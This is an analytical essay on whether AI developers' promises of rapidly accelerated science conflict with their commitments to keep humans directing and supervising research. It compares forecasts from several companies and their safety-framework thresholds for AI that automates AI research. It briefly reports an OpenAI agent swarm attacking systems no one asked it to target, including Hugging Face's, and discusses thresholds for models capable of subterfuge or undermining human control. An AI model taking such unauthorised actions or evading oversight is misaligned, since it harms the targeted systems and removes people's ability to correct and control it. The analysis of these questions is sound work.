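# AI developers' promises of accelerated science and their commitment to human oversight

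## The promise of faster science and the promise of human oversight

The companies that build the most capable AI systems say that AI will speed up scientific research enough to produce cures for most major diseases within years. They also say that people must stay in control of these systems, and that some kinds of unsupervised AI work are dangerous. These positions are compatible if people can keep choosing the problems and judging the results while AI does the rest of the work quickly, but they conflict if research can reach the promised speed only when AI doesn't have to wait for people.

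On 12 September 2026 the chief executive of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, put both statements into one essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He began with his belief that AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years, then called on the industry to slow the rate at which it improves its models. One reason was that AI now helps to build the next generation of AI, which in his view has made progress drastically faster since about the summer. The other was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. By "pacing" Amodei means that developers take enough time to make their models behave as intended and to safeguard them, and that outside evaluators confirm it. He does not want a halt. He thinks that even an extra year or two before models reach critical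 levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, and that progress will still seem fast.

Six days earlier, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had published a similar pair of promises. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) sets a goal of an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The company wrote that whether and how to proceed must depend on its ability to preserve human control and on informed democratic choices. It also conceded that it does not yet know how to safely reach the point where AI improves itself without people. OpenAI also argues that speed could help safety, because an automated researcher could work on alignment (making AI systems pursue what people intend) and on defences against dangerous AI.

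### Decisions and labour in a research project

Any research project mixes decisions with labour, and the two promises bear on them differently. Take a team that is looking for a cancer drug. Its project involves:

1. Choosing the question: which cancer, and which protein in it to attack.
2. Designing the study: which compounds to test, in which cells, against what comparison.
3. Doing the work: making the compounds, running the tests, writing the code that processes the data.
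4. Interpreting the results: whether an effect is real and whether it means what the team hoped.
5. Deciding what comes next: another round, a bigger study, a different protein, or giving up.
6. Approving use: whether the drug goes into patients.

Only the third item is mostly labour. AI research divides up in much the same way. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by the research institute Epoch AI, attempts to list everything that researchers at a leading AI company do. The list is modelled on the American government's database of occupations and sorts more than sixty tasks into six phases: decide, design, build, run, analyze and communicate. "Build" and "run" cover the labour. "Run" also includes releasing a finished system to the public, which is a reason to keep the approval of use as a separate item, because software can carry out a release but deciding to release a model is a judgement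 about risk.

OpenAI's account of its own staff matches the list fairly closely. People there still choose the research goals, decide which findings deserve a follow-up, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. That leaves design and labour as the parts that could be delegated.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, with data up to May 2026, describes delegation to AI as moving through the same stages as delegation to human employees. A new engineer gets a specified job, such as repairing a broken export button. A more experienced engineer gets a goal without a method, such as finding out why the network slows down under heavy load. The most senior people decide what the team should build next quarter. Anthropic reports that Claude already matches or beats skilled people at executing a well-specified experiment, but that large gaps remain when it has to use judgement to choose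 goals.

The systems that take on this work are agents, which are AI systems that pursue a goal over many steps, using tools and acting on computers or equipment, without a person prompting each step. For example, an agent told to "find out why this compound kills healthy cells" might search the literature, order tests and analyse the data over two days. A chatbot that answers a question about a protein is not an agent.

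**Human direction** means that people choose the problems, judge the results and decide what to pursue next, whoever carries out the work. In the list above, people keep items 1, 4 and 5. People can direct a project while handing over much of the work. In a project that Anthropic published in April 2026, people chose an open problem in AI safety (roughly, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one) and wrote the scoring rubric. Claude-based agents then proposed the hypotheses, designed and ran every experiment, and shared findings with one another. The score measured how much a method closed the gap between what the weak supervisor achieves alone and what the strong model achieves when it learns from correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, with about $18,000 of computing. Anthropic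 adds that the result did not carry over cleanly to production-scale models. The project was also unusually convenient because a rubric fixed in advance replaced much of the judging that a research team normally does as it goes along.

**Human supervision** is weaker than human direction. People can watch the work and intervene, but they do not choose or approve each step. A supervisor can stop a project they had no part in starting. **Human oversight** covers both direction and supervision, and means people's ability to see, correct and stop what an AI system does. **Full autonomy** means the work needs no person at all.

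OpenAI says it has already built an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human *direction*. The automated researcher it plans for 2028 is to work under human *supervision*. Fortune (2026) describes that later system as one that could set its own research questions. If so, AI would take over choosing the questions, while people would keep the ability to watch and intervene. OpenAI has not specified which decisions the supervisor would retain.

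How long an agent works unattended doesn't determine whether people direct its research. One agent may run for a week on a question that a person chose, then give that person its results. Another may check in every ten minutes but pick the questions itself. People direct the first agent's research but not the second's, even though the first has more freedom of action.

### Epoch AI's automation levels

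Alongside its task list, Epoch AI proposed a 0-to-5 rating of how much of each task current AI performs. Anthropic has since adopted the scale to measure its own research, labeling the levels AL0 to AL5.

| Level | Epoch AI's label | What AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL0 | Not used | Nothing | Everything |
| AL1 | Marginal | Helps with the odd lookup, idea or polish of a text | Work as they did before |
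| AL2 | Assists | Speeds up or improves parts of the task | Drive the work and review all of it |
| AL3 | Collaborates | Does large pieces under close direction | Make the calls and join the pieces |
| AL4 | Leads | Does most of the task from a broad request | Supervise, correct course, approve the output |
| AL5 | Autonomous | Does the whole task | Little or nothing |

Epoch AI's list includes watching a training run (the long computation in which a model learns from data), catching problems as they emerge and getting the run back on course. These tasks show how the upper levels differ. Suppose that one night the model's error rate starts to climb when it should be falling.

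At AL3 an engineer sees the climb and asks an agent to compare the logs from before and after it began. The agent finds two possible causes. The engineer picks one, the agent writes the repair, and the engineer decides how far to roll the run back and restarts it. At AL4 the engineer has told the agent beforehand to keep the run healthy. The agent notices the climb, traces the cause, tries a repair on a small copy of the run and reports back. The engineer reads the report, perhaps asks for one more check, and approves the restart. At AL5 the agent notices the climb, finds the cause, repairs it and restarts the run itself. The engineer may read about it in a log the following week or may never check.

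Anthropic describes a case that seems to belong near AL4, although it gives no rating. A routine upgrade had begun to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude little more than some text and access to the computing cluster. Claude tested one setting at a time, isolated the debugging option that caused the crashes, reproduced the fault and confirmed a fix, all in about two hours. Anthropic estimates that the work would normally take two to three days. An engineer still had to decide which problem was worth solving.

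At AL5, in Anthropic's usage, humans no longer make that decision either. Mint reports that the company describes an AL5 system as one that would, with no human involvement, identify a problem, determine what needs doing, develop and test a solution, and deploy it. Anthropic has found no such work in any part of its research that it has measured.

That finding depends somewhat on wording. Epoch AI's level 5 allows "little or no human involvement", while Raj's *AI is now building AI* describes Anthropic's version as full autonomy without a human in the loop. A task that an engineer checks briefly once a week could count as level 5 for Epoch AI but fall short of AL5 for Anthropic. Epoch AI calls its own ratings quite subjective, and raters will disagree most at this boundary, where they have to decide how much a person's presence must matter to count as involvement.

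The scale also rates tasks one at a time, whereas direction is a property of a whole project. (The "close human direction" in Epoch AI's definition of AL3 means step-by-step instruction, which is narrower than human direction as defined above.) A laboratory could run every task in "build" and "run" at AL5 and people would still direct its research if they chose the questions and judged the results. But if AI only led the tasks in the "decide" phase, at AL4, agents would already be choosing what to work on and people would be approving the choice. Approval can be a real decision, but it can also become a habit, particularly when proposals arrive faster than anyone can read them. AL5 therefore matters most for the few tasks in which people now choose the question, judge the evidence and settle the next step.

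### Recursive self-improvement and the rest of science

Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build their own more capable successors, connects Amodei's promise about medicine with OpenAI's target for AI research. A developer trains a model, and the model writes code and runs experiments for the next one. The next model is better at this work or arrives sooner, and it does a larger part of the work on its own successor. As long as people choose the experiments and judge the results, each cycle has to wait for them at some point. Under full recursive self-improvement, it would not, and Anthropic expects that the pace would then depend on computing power and on how quickly AI finds more efficient ways to train and run models.

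Developers use "recursive self-improvement" in both a loose and a strict sense, which can make them seem to contradict themselves. Amodei wrote in September that it is starting to happen across the industry, including at Anthropic. Anthropic had earlier defined it as an AI system fully autonomously designing and developing its successor, and said the company was not there yet. These statements can both be true, because Amodei was describing a process that has begun but still involves people. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) covers an outside review in which METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as fast as a year earlier. According to an Anthropic co-founder's summary, METR also concluded that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training a model on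 its own, so at least some of the acceleration has come without recursive self-improvement in the strict sense.

Forecasts about science rely on this loop because developers expect the skills to transfer to other sciences. Anthropic reasons that systems able to automate AI research could therefore begin to revolutionize those fields. The expectation has some basis, since designing a fair comparison, noticing that a result looks too good and abandoning a dead end are useful in a biology laboratory as well as in an AI company. But AI research happens almost entirely on computers, where an experiment can return a score within hours, while cells take time to grow and clinical trials need patients. Anthropic concedes that more intelligence cannot reveal what a drug does over decades of use. A system might therefore be as skilled in medicine as in AI research but progress much more slowly.

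According to Epoch AI, many experts want to know when AI research will run without people because they expect AI progress to speed up massively from then on. They estimate the date by extending trends in computing power or in the length of tasks AI can complete. Epoch AI objects that such trends favour what is easy to measure and can miss much of what researchers do, such as coordinating five projects at once with no clear criterion of success. It also notes that the acceleration could start well before full automation, since partial help already speeds researchers up. The date in a forecast about disease can therefore depend on a forecast about AI research, including its assumptions about human involvement.

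That assumption divides the promised acceleration into two parts. The *human-directed speedup* is the acceleration available while people still choose problems and judge results. The *autonomous speedup* is the further acceleration available only when AI does those things too. The two promises conflict more when the autonomous speedup is large relative to the human-directed one. If a field moved ten times faster under human direction and twelve times faster without it, a developer could keep people in charge and still deliver most of the promised speedup. If the figures were two and fifty, keeping people in charge would mean giving up most of the gain, and commercial pressure to let AI take over would be strong.

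Does the promised speed require AL5 in the tasks where people now choose and judge? And when developers publish a date for curing most diseases, do they say which of the two speedups they are counting on?

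## Who directs the research in developers' forecasts

To tell which speedup a forecaster has in mind, a reader can ask who chooses the problems, who judges the results, what speed or date the forecaster gives, and whether there is a separate figure for the case in which people keep directing the research. Developers usually leave the last question unanswered. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) comes closest to an answer, because it describes one future in which people keep directing AI research and another in which they mostly don't.

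### Anthropic's three futures

In the first scenario Anthropic considers, AI progress stalls, either because more computing power and data cannot supply the judgement that separates a great researcher from a competent one, or because chip factories and power grids fail to keep up with demand. Even then, Anthropic expects today's models to bring about a great deal of change as they spread. A 100-person company could increasingly do the work of a 1,000-person one, with each employee directing a hierarchy of agents. In an early example from computer security, Anthropic's model Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities in important software within weeks, and defenders now have more trouble patching flaws than finding them. Anthropic thinks a stall unlikely, since none of the abilities it measures has levelled off so far.

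Anthropic considers a future of compounding gains much more likely, and says the evidence supports this. In that future, AI does a substantial part of the work of developing AI, while people continue to set the research directions and judge the results. This is human direction as defined above. Anthropic says 100-person companies could then do the work of organisations with 10,000 or 100,000 people. Output per person would rise a hundredfold or a thousandfold, compared with roughly tenfold in the stall scenario.

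Those figures measure size, but a forecast about disease needs a measure of speed. A drug company with 10,000 employees doesn't finish a drug a hundred times sooner than one with 100. It runs more projects at once, and some go faster because more people can work on them. Anthropic also reports that its staff now come up with far more ideas, tools and simulations than they can pursue, and that human review of code has become a bottleneck. It explains both with Amdahl's law, which says that the parts of a process that aren't accelerated limit the speed of the whole.

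The remaining future is full recursive self-improvement, in which the pace depends on computing power and people shift most of their effort to overseeing and verifying a growing "virtual lab". Anthropic gives no multiplier or date for this future and admits that it has no good intuitions about what it would look like. It also raises the possibility that models would be wise enough to halt development themselves if they couldn't work out how to keep their successors aligned.

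Anthropic places its large scientific promises in this future. It expects skills from AI research to transfer to other sciences, and suggests that self-improving AI could bring, "quickly in some domains", many of the benefits in *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei's 2024 essay about what AI could do for health and prosperity. It also suggests that robotics might follow soon after, and that more powerful intelligence might help people run more productive clinical trials.

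Anthropic says that, with compounding gains, people would work with AI systems to scale up research and "generate new insights". It expects a revolution in knowledge work and government services, and warns that governments could use the same gains to watch whole populations. It doesn't name a disease, a field of science or a date. Of the futures that developers forecast, this is the only one with both human direction and a number, and the new insights are the only scientific result given for it.

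This could mean that Anthropic believes the great advances in medicine depend on AI that builds itself. It could also be an accident of how the essay is written, since its subject is AI research and it mentions other sciences only late and briefly. The second reading fits the text better. Anthropic makes the transfer to other fields depend on systems "capable of automated AI research and development", and its compounding-gains future already includes substantially automated AI development. An agent that can run a well-specified experiment on a language model might help to run one on a protein, whether a person or an AI chose the experiment. Anthropic does not rule out large medical gains under human direction.

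Anthropic makes a fairly strong argument that human direction slows research only a little, at least in AI. It considers the objection that humans still choose the problems and that this is the work that matters most. It replies that breakthroughs such as the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, come years apart. Between them, researchers scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again, and Anthropic says Claude is already good at that. Even if Claude never acquires good research taste, people could spend most of their time on the few percent of the work that consists of setting directions, and each of them would steer far more research than before. Anthropic calls this the conservative reading of its evidence and says it still implies compounding acceleration. On the less conservative reading, taste is one more ability that AI lacks for a while and then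 learns.

Whether the argument carries over to medicine depends on how much each choice affects the outcome. Chemists also work in loops, making a compound, testing it, adjusting it and testing again. But a drug project begins with a choice of which protein to target, and if that choice is wrong, faster chemistry helps the team find out sooner. That is useful, but much less so than choosing correctly, and in the compounding-gains future people still make the choice. Anthropic doesn't estimate how often such choices decide the outcome in biology, so we can't tell from its essay how much of the *Machines of Loving Grace* programme people could continue to direct.

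### OpenAI's automated researcher

OpenAI has kept the same two target dates since October 2025, but descriptions of what it aims to achieve by them have shifted. Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (2026) reports that in a livestream that month, chief executive Sam Altman called it "plausible" that the company would have an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028. He added that these goals had been the main focus of OpenAI's research programme. The Information attributed the same dates to Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and summarised his second goal as systems that can do more advanced AI research. Altman's phrase "a legitimate AI researcher" could mean a system that takes research assignments or one that sets them.

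Pachocki discussed the 2028 system in an interview with MIT Technology Review in March 2026. Heaven (2026), in *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher*, described it as a team of agents that can tackle problems too large or complex for people. The problems might come from mathematics, physics, biology, chemistry, business or policy, as long as a person can put them into text, code or whiteboard scribbles. Pachocki expected to reach a point where "you kind of have a whole research lab in a data center". Of course, he said, "you still want people in charge and setting the goals".

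That remark answers the question of who chooses the problems, but how much of the research people direct depends on how broad the goals are. A person might ask the data-centre laboratory whether blocking a certain protein kills a certain kind of tumour cell, or might ask it to find a treatment for pancreatic cancer. In the first case, people have already made most of the choices that shape the project. In the second, the person has only set the goal, and the agents pick the protein, the experiments and the moment to give up. The second case is much closer to what OpenAI hopes to build, since a system for problems that people can't cope with is of little use if people must first break those problems into pieces.

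Judging raises a similar difficulty. People can sometimes check an answer they couldn't have found. Software can verify a mathematical proof line by line, and a trial can show that a drug works even if nobody follows the reasoning that produced it. People are less able to judge the intermediate decisions, such as whether an odd result is an error or a discovery, when the agents produce more work than any team can read.

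Pachocki himself was not ready to hand over that much. In the same interview, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist trusts AI with experiments*, he said AI could now finish in a weekend what used to take him a week of coding, but he wouldn't let it design a whole complex system. He said this in March, and OpenAI has released stronger models since. He also did not expect AI to be as smart as people in all ways by 2028, and thought it didn't need to be in order to transform research.

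Doug Downey of the Allen Institute for AI, who has no connection to OpenAI, told Heaven that errors compound when an agent chains many tasks together, which is a reason to keep people involved for longer. If an agent gets each step right 95% of the time and every step depends on the one before, it completes ten steps without an error about 60% of the time and twenty steps about 36% of the time. A person who checks the work every few steps adds a delay but can stop an error from affecting later steps. If agents can't catch their own errors, human checks may therefore speed a project up as well as slow it down, and the speedup from autonomy would be smaller than it seems. That speedup would grow as the error rate fell.

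On 6 September 2026, OpenAI promised an AI researcher that works under human supervision. Fortune was less cautious in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026), which described a system that could set its own research questions and would run experiments with less human input or supervision. OpenAI's post contains neither claim.

Kahn's reading remains reasonable. A company choosing its words with care is unlikely to have moved by accident from human *direction* for the intern to human *supervision* for the researcher, and people can supervise an agent that sets its own questions. OpenAI's statement that people "still set our research priorities" counts against this reading. But the word "still" ties the statement to September 2026, and OpenAI did not commit to keeping it true in March 2028.

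Pachocki published his own essay, *An Alien Mind*, on the same day. Kahn quotes his view that the core challenge in automating AI research is to do it in a way that "keeps people a part of the continued improvement process". This wording does not require people to be in charge, since it would cover a committee that read a monthly report as well as a team that chose every experiment.

OpenAI gives no figure for the speed of research. It reports that its staff use agents much more than before, but warns that overall progress probably won't speed up as much, because the tasks that are hardest to automate will take a larger share of researchers' effort. It also says that the reasons for building automated research don't necessarily mean it should pursue rapid recursive self-improvement. Its scientific promise is similarly vague. It says that automated research, done responsibly, would yield models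 that "directly enhance human welfare" and make advanced intelligence cheaper.

In *The jagged frontier*, an update of 18 November 2026, OpenAI wrote that people remain central to AI development and that its reporting should not be read as an intention to pursue full recursive self-improvement. The update also gives some evidence of who supplies the ideas, as Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports. The pretraining researchers, who worked on the long first stage in which a model learns from data, credited people with every idea they considered central to GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, they described working out some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights, and another said the main idea was their own but worked well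 only after Codex suggested a change.

Researchers working on later stages of training and on safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named for both models. These recollections come from people with some stake in the answer, so they may understate what Codex contributed. Even so, they show that people led on ideas for both models, which were released about eleven weeks apart, and that the lead narrowed in one area. One researcher OpenAI interviewed had no confidence that people would keep their advantage for long.

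### Amodei's forecast about disease

The forecast that AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years goes back to Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He predicted that AI could compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years, counted from the arrival of "powerful AI", a condition he has since stopped repeating. He used that term for a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, running as millions of copies. It would autonomously complete tasks lasting hours, days or weeks, asking for clarification when necessary, as a capable employee would.

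He also described AI as directing the research. He asked readers to imagine AI as a virtual biologist that does everything biologists do, rather than as a way to analyse data. It would design experiments, invent new methods of measurement, and run the experiments through laboratory robots or tell people which ones to run. In the last case, he compared the AI to a principal investigator, the scientist who heads a laboratory, and the people to graduate students.

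In forecasting a tenfold acceleration, Amodei assumed that AI would choose the experiments and interpret them. He didn't expect a hundredfold acceleration because he had allowed for the slowness of cells, animals and clinical trials. He gave no figure for a biology in which scientists remain the principal investigators and AI does the rest, so it is unclear how much of the speedup in his 2024 forecast depends on AI directing the research. People would presumably still choose which disease to work on, and regulators would still decide whether a drug reaches patients.

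When Amodei restated the forecast in September 2026, he wrote of "the next 5–10 years" without the condition about powerful AI. EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Could Make Four Diseases Less Intractable* (2026) reports that he repeated it in November in Anthropic's video for investors ahead of its stock market listing. The article notes that the original timeline was conditional and set different goals for different diseases. NDTV's *Cancer Will Be History In 10 Years* quotes him telling the investors that cancer, Alzheimer's disease, heart disease and mental illness would all be "relics of the past" in less than a decade, "if we do this right".

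The two versions agree if powerful AI is arriving about now. Amodei wrote in 2024 that it could come as early as 2026, though he allowed that it might take much longer. But someone who reads only the later version will assume that the forecast period has already begun, and won't learn that the original estimate depended on a virtual biologist.

Drug developers have objected to the timeline. Jeff Leiden, the executive chairman of Vertex Pharmaceuticals, dismissed such dates and described a test in which his company had roughly 50 AI firms search through 10,000 compounds. None produced a working drug on its own, according to NDTV. The test is evidence against AI discovering drugs independently, at least with the tools Vertex tried. It is much weaker evidence about whether AI can speed up research that people direct, because a tool that can't find a drug on its own may still save chemists a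 year.

### Clark, Hassabis and Microsoft AI

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has made the most explicit forecast of autonomous AI development. In May 2026 he gave a 60% or higher chance that an AI model will fully train its own successor by the end of 2028, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*. He pictured a person telling the system to make a better version of itself, after which it "just goes off and does that completely autonomously". He said people outside the technology have always had to come up with the ideas that go into it, which would change if his forecast is right.

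Clark connects a model that trains its successor without people to medicine, though less directly than Amodei does. He asks what society would do with abundance in many fields of science at once, and worries that today's institutions have very little capacity for new drug candidates. He doesn't say that this abundance requires such a model, but he raises the prospect of abundance while explaining what an intelligence explosion, a sudden and very rapid self-improvement of AI, could bring. He says Anthropic and other companies would "steer that technology" towards domains where progress is very hard, such as cancer research. In his account, people would still choose the field, which is the broadest choice in research and perhaps the easiest for them to keep.

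Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind and now Alphabet's chief scientist, said in October 2026 that artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means the full range of human cognitive abilities, was two to three years away. Earlier that year he had said three to five years. Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026) draws on a Wall Street Journal profile in which he hopes to apply AGI to physics first, with it working alongside human scientists. He described curing cancer as involving "hard things, but not impossible things", and set no date. NDTV credits him with bolder suggestions that AI could cut a decade of drug discovery to weeks and might bring cures for all diseases within a decade.

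The word "alongside" does not specify who picks the problem. Hassabis's test for AGI suggests that he wants the system to be able to choose it. An AI would be trained only on what physicists knew shortly before one of Einstein's discoveries, then tested on whether it could make the discovery itself. In Free Press Journal's version, the AI would derive general relativity from the knowledge of 1911. Exame's *Demis Hassabis prevê IA com capacidades humanas em dois a três anos* (2026), which draws on the same profile, describes it reaching the results of 1905 from the knowledge of 1901. In either version, the system would have to recognize that existing physics needed a new theory, which goes well beyond answering a question someone else posed.

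Hassabis's drug company, Isomorphic Labs, which raised $2.1 billion in 2026, describes a more modest division of labour. It says that its models estimate how molecules interact with their targets and help researchers select candidates. Humans direct this work, and the company's description makes no claim about speed. Google's leaders describe their AI research in similar terms. The post *2027*, in the personal newsletter therandomarchivist, reports that the co-founder Sergey Brin spoke in October of starting to get onto a treadmill of recursive self-improvement, and explained that researchers and models were working together on the next models. The newsletter is a weak source and gives no figure for the speed.

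Microsoft AI has come closest to promising medical gains without high autonomy. Its chief executive, Mustafa Suleyman, argued in *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (November 2025) for very capable systems that concentrate on particular problems and operate within limits, rather than an unbounded entity with a high degree of autonomy. One of his main examples was medicine, where he expected expert-level performance across the full range of diagnosis, and strong planning and prediction in clinics.

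People can promise substantial medical benefits while ruling out high autonomy for AI. But better diagnosis differs from a cure for Alzheimer's disease, because doctors could achieve it by applying existing medical knowledge to more patients, more accurately, without any new discovery. Suleyman did not estimate how much AI would speed up research or what benefits his limits would forgo, so his statement can't be compared with Amodei's tenfold figure.

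### The answers side by side

| Forecast | Who chooses the problems? | Who judges the results? | Speed or date | Separate figure if people keep directing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: compounding gains | People | People | 100 people do the work of 10,000 or 100,000; no date | Yes, for an organisation's output; none for science |
| Anthropic: full recursive self-improvement | AI | AI, with people verifying | Computing power sets the pace; no figure or date | No |
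| OpenAI: automated researcher | People set the goals, according to Pachocki in March 2026; unspecified in September | Unspecified beyond "human supervision" | March 2028; no speed | No |
| Amodei: disease | AI, in the 2024 description | AI in the laboratory; regulators for new drugs | Most major diseases in 5 to 10 years | No |
| Axios on Clark: a model trains its successor | AI, after one instruction | AI | At least 60% likely by the end of 2028 | No |
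| Free Press Journal on Hassabis: AGI and disease | AI alongside scientists | Unspecified | AGI in two to three years; no date for cancer | No |
| Microsoft AI: humanist superintelligence | People, who set the limits | Unspecified | None | No |

Developers who give dates or make large promises for medicine mostly describe an AI that directs the work, or leave open who directs it. Where people clearly direct the work, the promised gains are in office work, diagnosis or the size of organisation that a small team could match. This doesn't show that cures require autonomous AI. The companies have published no estimate of what medicine would gain under continued human direction, which could be a lot or a little, so nobody can tell from these forecasts how much of the promised speed would be lost under a rule requiring human direction.

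### An outside forecast with a figure for each stage

Forecasters outside the companies have shown that such figures are possible. In April 2025, the AI Futures Project, a research group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published a scenario called *AI 2027*. The group also estimated how much faster AI research would go as AI took over more of the work, and expressed this as a progress multiplier. With a multiplier of 5, a company makes as much algorithmic progress in one year as its researchers would make in five years without AI.

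| Stage | What AI can do | Multiplier | Time needed for a year of unaided human progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | All the coding in AI research, faster than the best engineers and in many copies | 5 | About ten weeks |
| Superhuman AI researcher | Every intellectual task in AI research | 25 | About two weeks |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | AI research, vastly better than the best human researcher | 250 | About a day and a half |
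| Artificial superintelligence | Every intellectual task, vastly better than the best human | 2,000 | A little over four hours |

A superhuman coder builds and runs experiments. It doesn't have to be able to think of them or decide which ones should get computing power, so people would have to keep doing that. The multiplier of 5 is therefore a rough estimate of the speedup in AI research under human direction. A superhuman AI researcher can also choose and judge experiments, and the multiplier rises to 25. On these figures, a company that insisted on human direction would still go five times faster than it would without AI, but a rival that dropped the requirement would go five times faster than that. The gap widens with each later stage, which would increase the commercial pressure to remove people from the decisions.

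The multipliers are judgements, not measurements, and the group has since rebuilt its model and revised its dates, so the gaps between the stages matter more than the exact values. The multipliers describe research on algorithms, which runs on computers. The same fivefold gap may not appear in medicine, where projects have to wait for patients and cells no matter who directs them. If waiting takes up most of the time, an AI that chose its own experiments might be little faster than one that carried out experiments people chose.

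The stages describe what AI can do, but a company can decide to keep people directing the research. A company with a superhuman AI researcher could still have people choose the problems, perhaps from a list the system had ranked. Its speedup would probably be more than 5 times, since the advice would be good and people would reject fewer sound ideas, and less than 25 times, since the system would spend part of its time waiting. The AI Futures Project has no stage for such a company, but Pachocki described one when he spoke of a whole research laboratory in a data centre, with people in charge and setting the goals.

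## Which kinds of AI autonomy the safety statements treat as dangerous

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google build their safety policies around capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a developer commits itself to stronger safeguards. All three set thresholds for AI that takes over AI research. None of the policies commits its company to having people choose the research problems or judge the results, though a safety policy is the natural place to promise that people will stay in charge of research. The companies mostly promise to protect the model from theft, to monitor it, and to argue in writing that the remaining risk is acceptable.

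Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models, reached version 3.1 in April. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* dates from April 2025. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported on 18 August that OpenAI planned to replace it. Two weeks later, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI still used the old framework to classify its new model. On 28 September, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI described new guidelines for training and said it was working on a framework to codify them. No successor seems to have appeared since, so the comparison here uses OpenAI's 2025 thresholds.

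| Threshold | A model crosses it when | What the company then does |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: automated research | It can "fully automate, or otherwise dramatically accelerate" the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields such as energy, robotics, weapons and AI | Logs and monitors its AI development, tests models for hidden aims, strengthens security, publishes its reasoning for outside review |
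| Anthropic: misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | People rely on it heavily, it has wide access, and it has some capacity for "autonomous, goal-directed operation and subterfuge" | Reports on the model's abilities and tendencies, its own monitoring and the overall risk |
| OpenAI: self-improvement, High | It helps every researcher as much as a strong mid-career engineer would, compared with 2024 | Protects the model against theft |
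| OpenAI: self-improvement, Critical | It amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or yields a generation of progress in a fifth of the time needed in 2024, for several months | Halts development until it has defined sufficient safeguards |
| OpenAI: cybersecurity, Critical | It can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems "without a person guiding each step" | Applies safeguards during development as well as before release |
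| Google: research acceleration | Its use has led to AI progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates" | Recommends security level 3; reviews a safety case before release or high-risk internal use |
| Google: research automation | It can "fully automate the work of any team of researchers at Google" that improves AI, at comparable cost | Recommends security level 4 for the whole industry; reviews a safety case as above |
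| Google: stealth and situational awareness | Google "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control" | Assesses the risk periodically and adds monitoring if necessary |

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risks are acceptable. Google takes its security levels from a scale, developed by the research organisation RAND, that rates how well a developer protects a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. A "misaligned" system pursues aims its developers did not intend.

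### AI that builds AI

Anthropic would consider its automated-research threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It would also consider the threshold met if AI progress sped up dramatically and the probable cause was that AI had automated research. The second condition depends on the pace of progress and its cause, so it could be met even if people still directed the research and chose every experiment.

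Anthropic defines a dramatic speedup as doubling the rate of progress. In its example, a developer ordinarily triples both its computing power and the efficiency of its algorithms each year, so the effective scale of its training grows ninefold in one year and 81-fold in two. A developer that achieves the 81-fold increase in a single year has doubled its rate of progress.

Computing power depends on factories and power stations, so this example assumes it still grows threefold in a year. For AI progress as a whole to run twice as fast, algorithms would then have to become 27 times as efficient in that year, which is three ordinary years of improvement (3 × 3 × 3). The AI Futures Project forecast that a superhuman coder would make algorithmic progress five times as fast, at a stage when people would still have to choose the experiments. Five years of algorithmic progress in one would make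 algorithms 243 times as efficient. Threefold growth in computing power would raise the total gain to 729-fold, which is three ordinary years of overall progress (9 × 9 × 9). If the forecast is right, a speedup directed entirely by people would take AI research well past the pace that Anthropic treats as dangerous.

To meet Anthropic's threshold, the pace of progress must be double the fastest that the company has seen over at least three generations of models without significant help from AI. Automation must also plausibly account for much of the increase, and the trend must look likely to accelerate further. In July 2026 Anthropic ruled out a case that had been debated inside the company. If AI doubled the pace of progress while a chip shortage halved it, the observed pace would not change, and Anthropic would not consider the threshold met. It reasons that such a trend might continue at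 the same pace instead of accelerating. The company intends the threshold to catch the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, and concedes that this has been difficult to turn into a test. In the chip-shortage example, AI would already account for half of all progress, and the developer would depend on it heavily, before any of the threshold's safeguards were required.

Google separates speed from autonomy more clearly. Its acceleration level requires only that the company has used a model to speed up AI development and that progress has accelerated as a result. Its automation level depends on whether a model is able to do the work of a research team, even if Google never lets it. That level's cost condition is stricter than Anthropic's, so a system that could replace researchers at four times their cost would meet Anthropic's threshold but probably not Google's. Google also judges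 its own position partly by how much its research has sped up, because it believes no outsider is likely to put much more effort into automating AI research than it does.

Google recommends that developers apply level 4 security, its highest recommendation, to models that can automate AI research, but it notes that this protection does little good unless every leading developer adopts it. The newsletter author frontierrisk, in *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes the new version's stricter security levels but objects that the company still relies on its own judgement, with limited accountability to outsiders.

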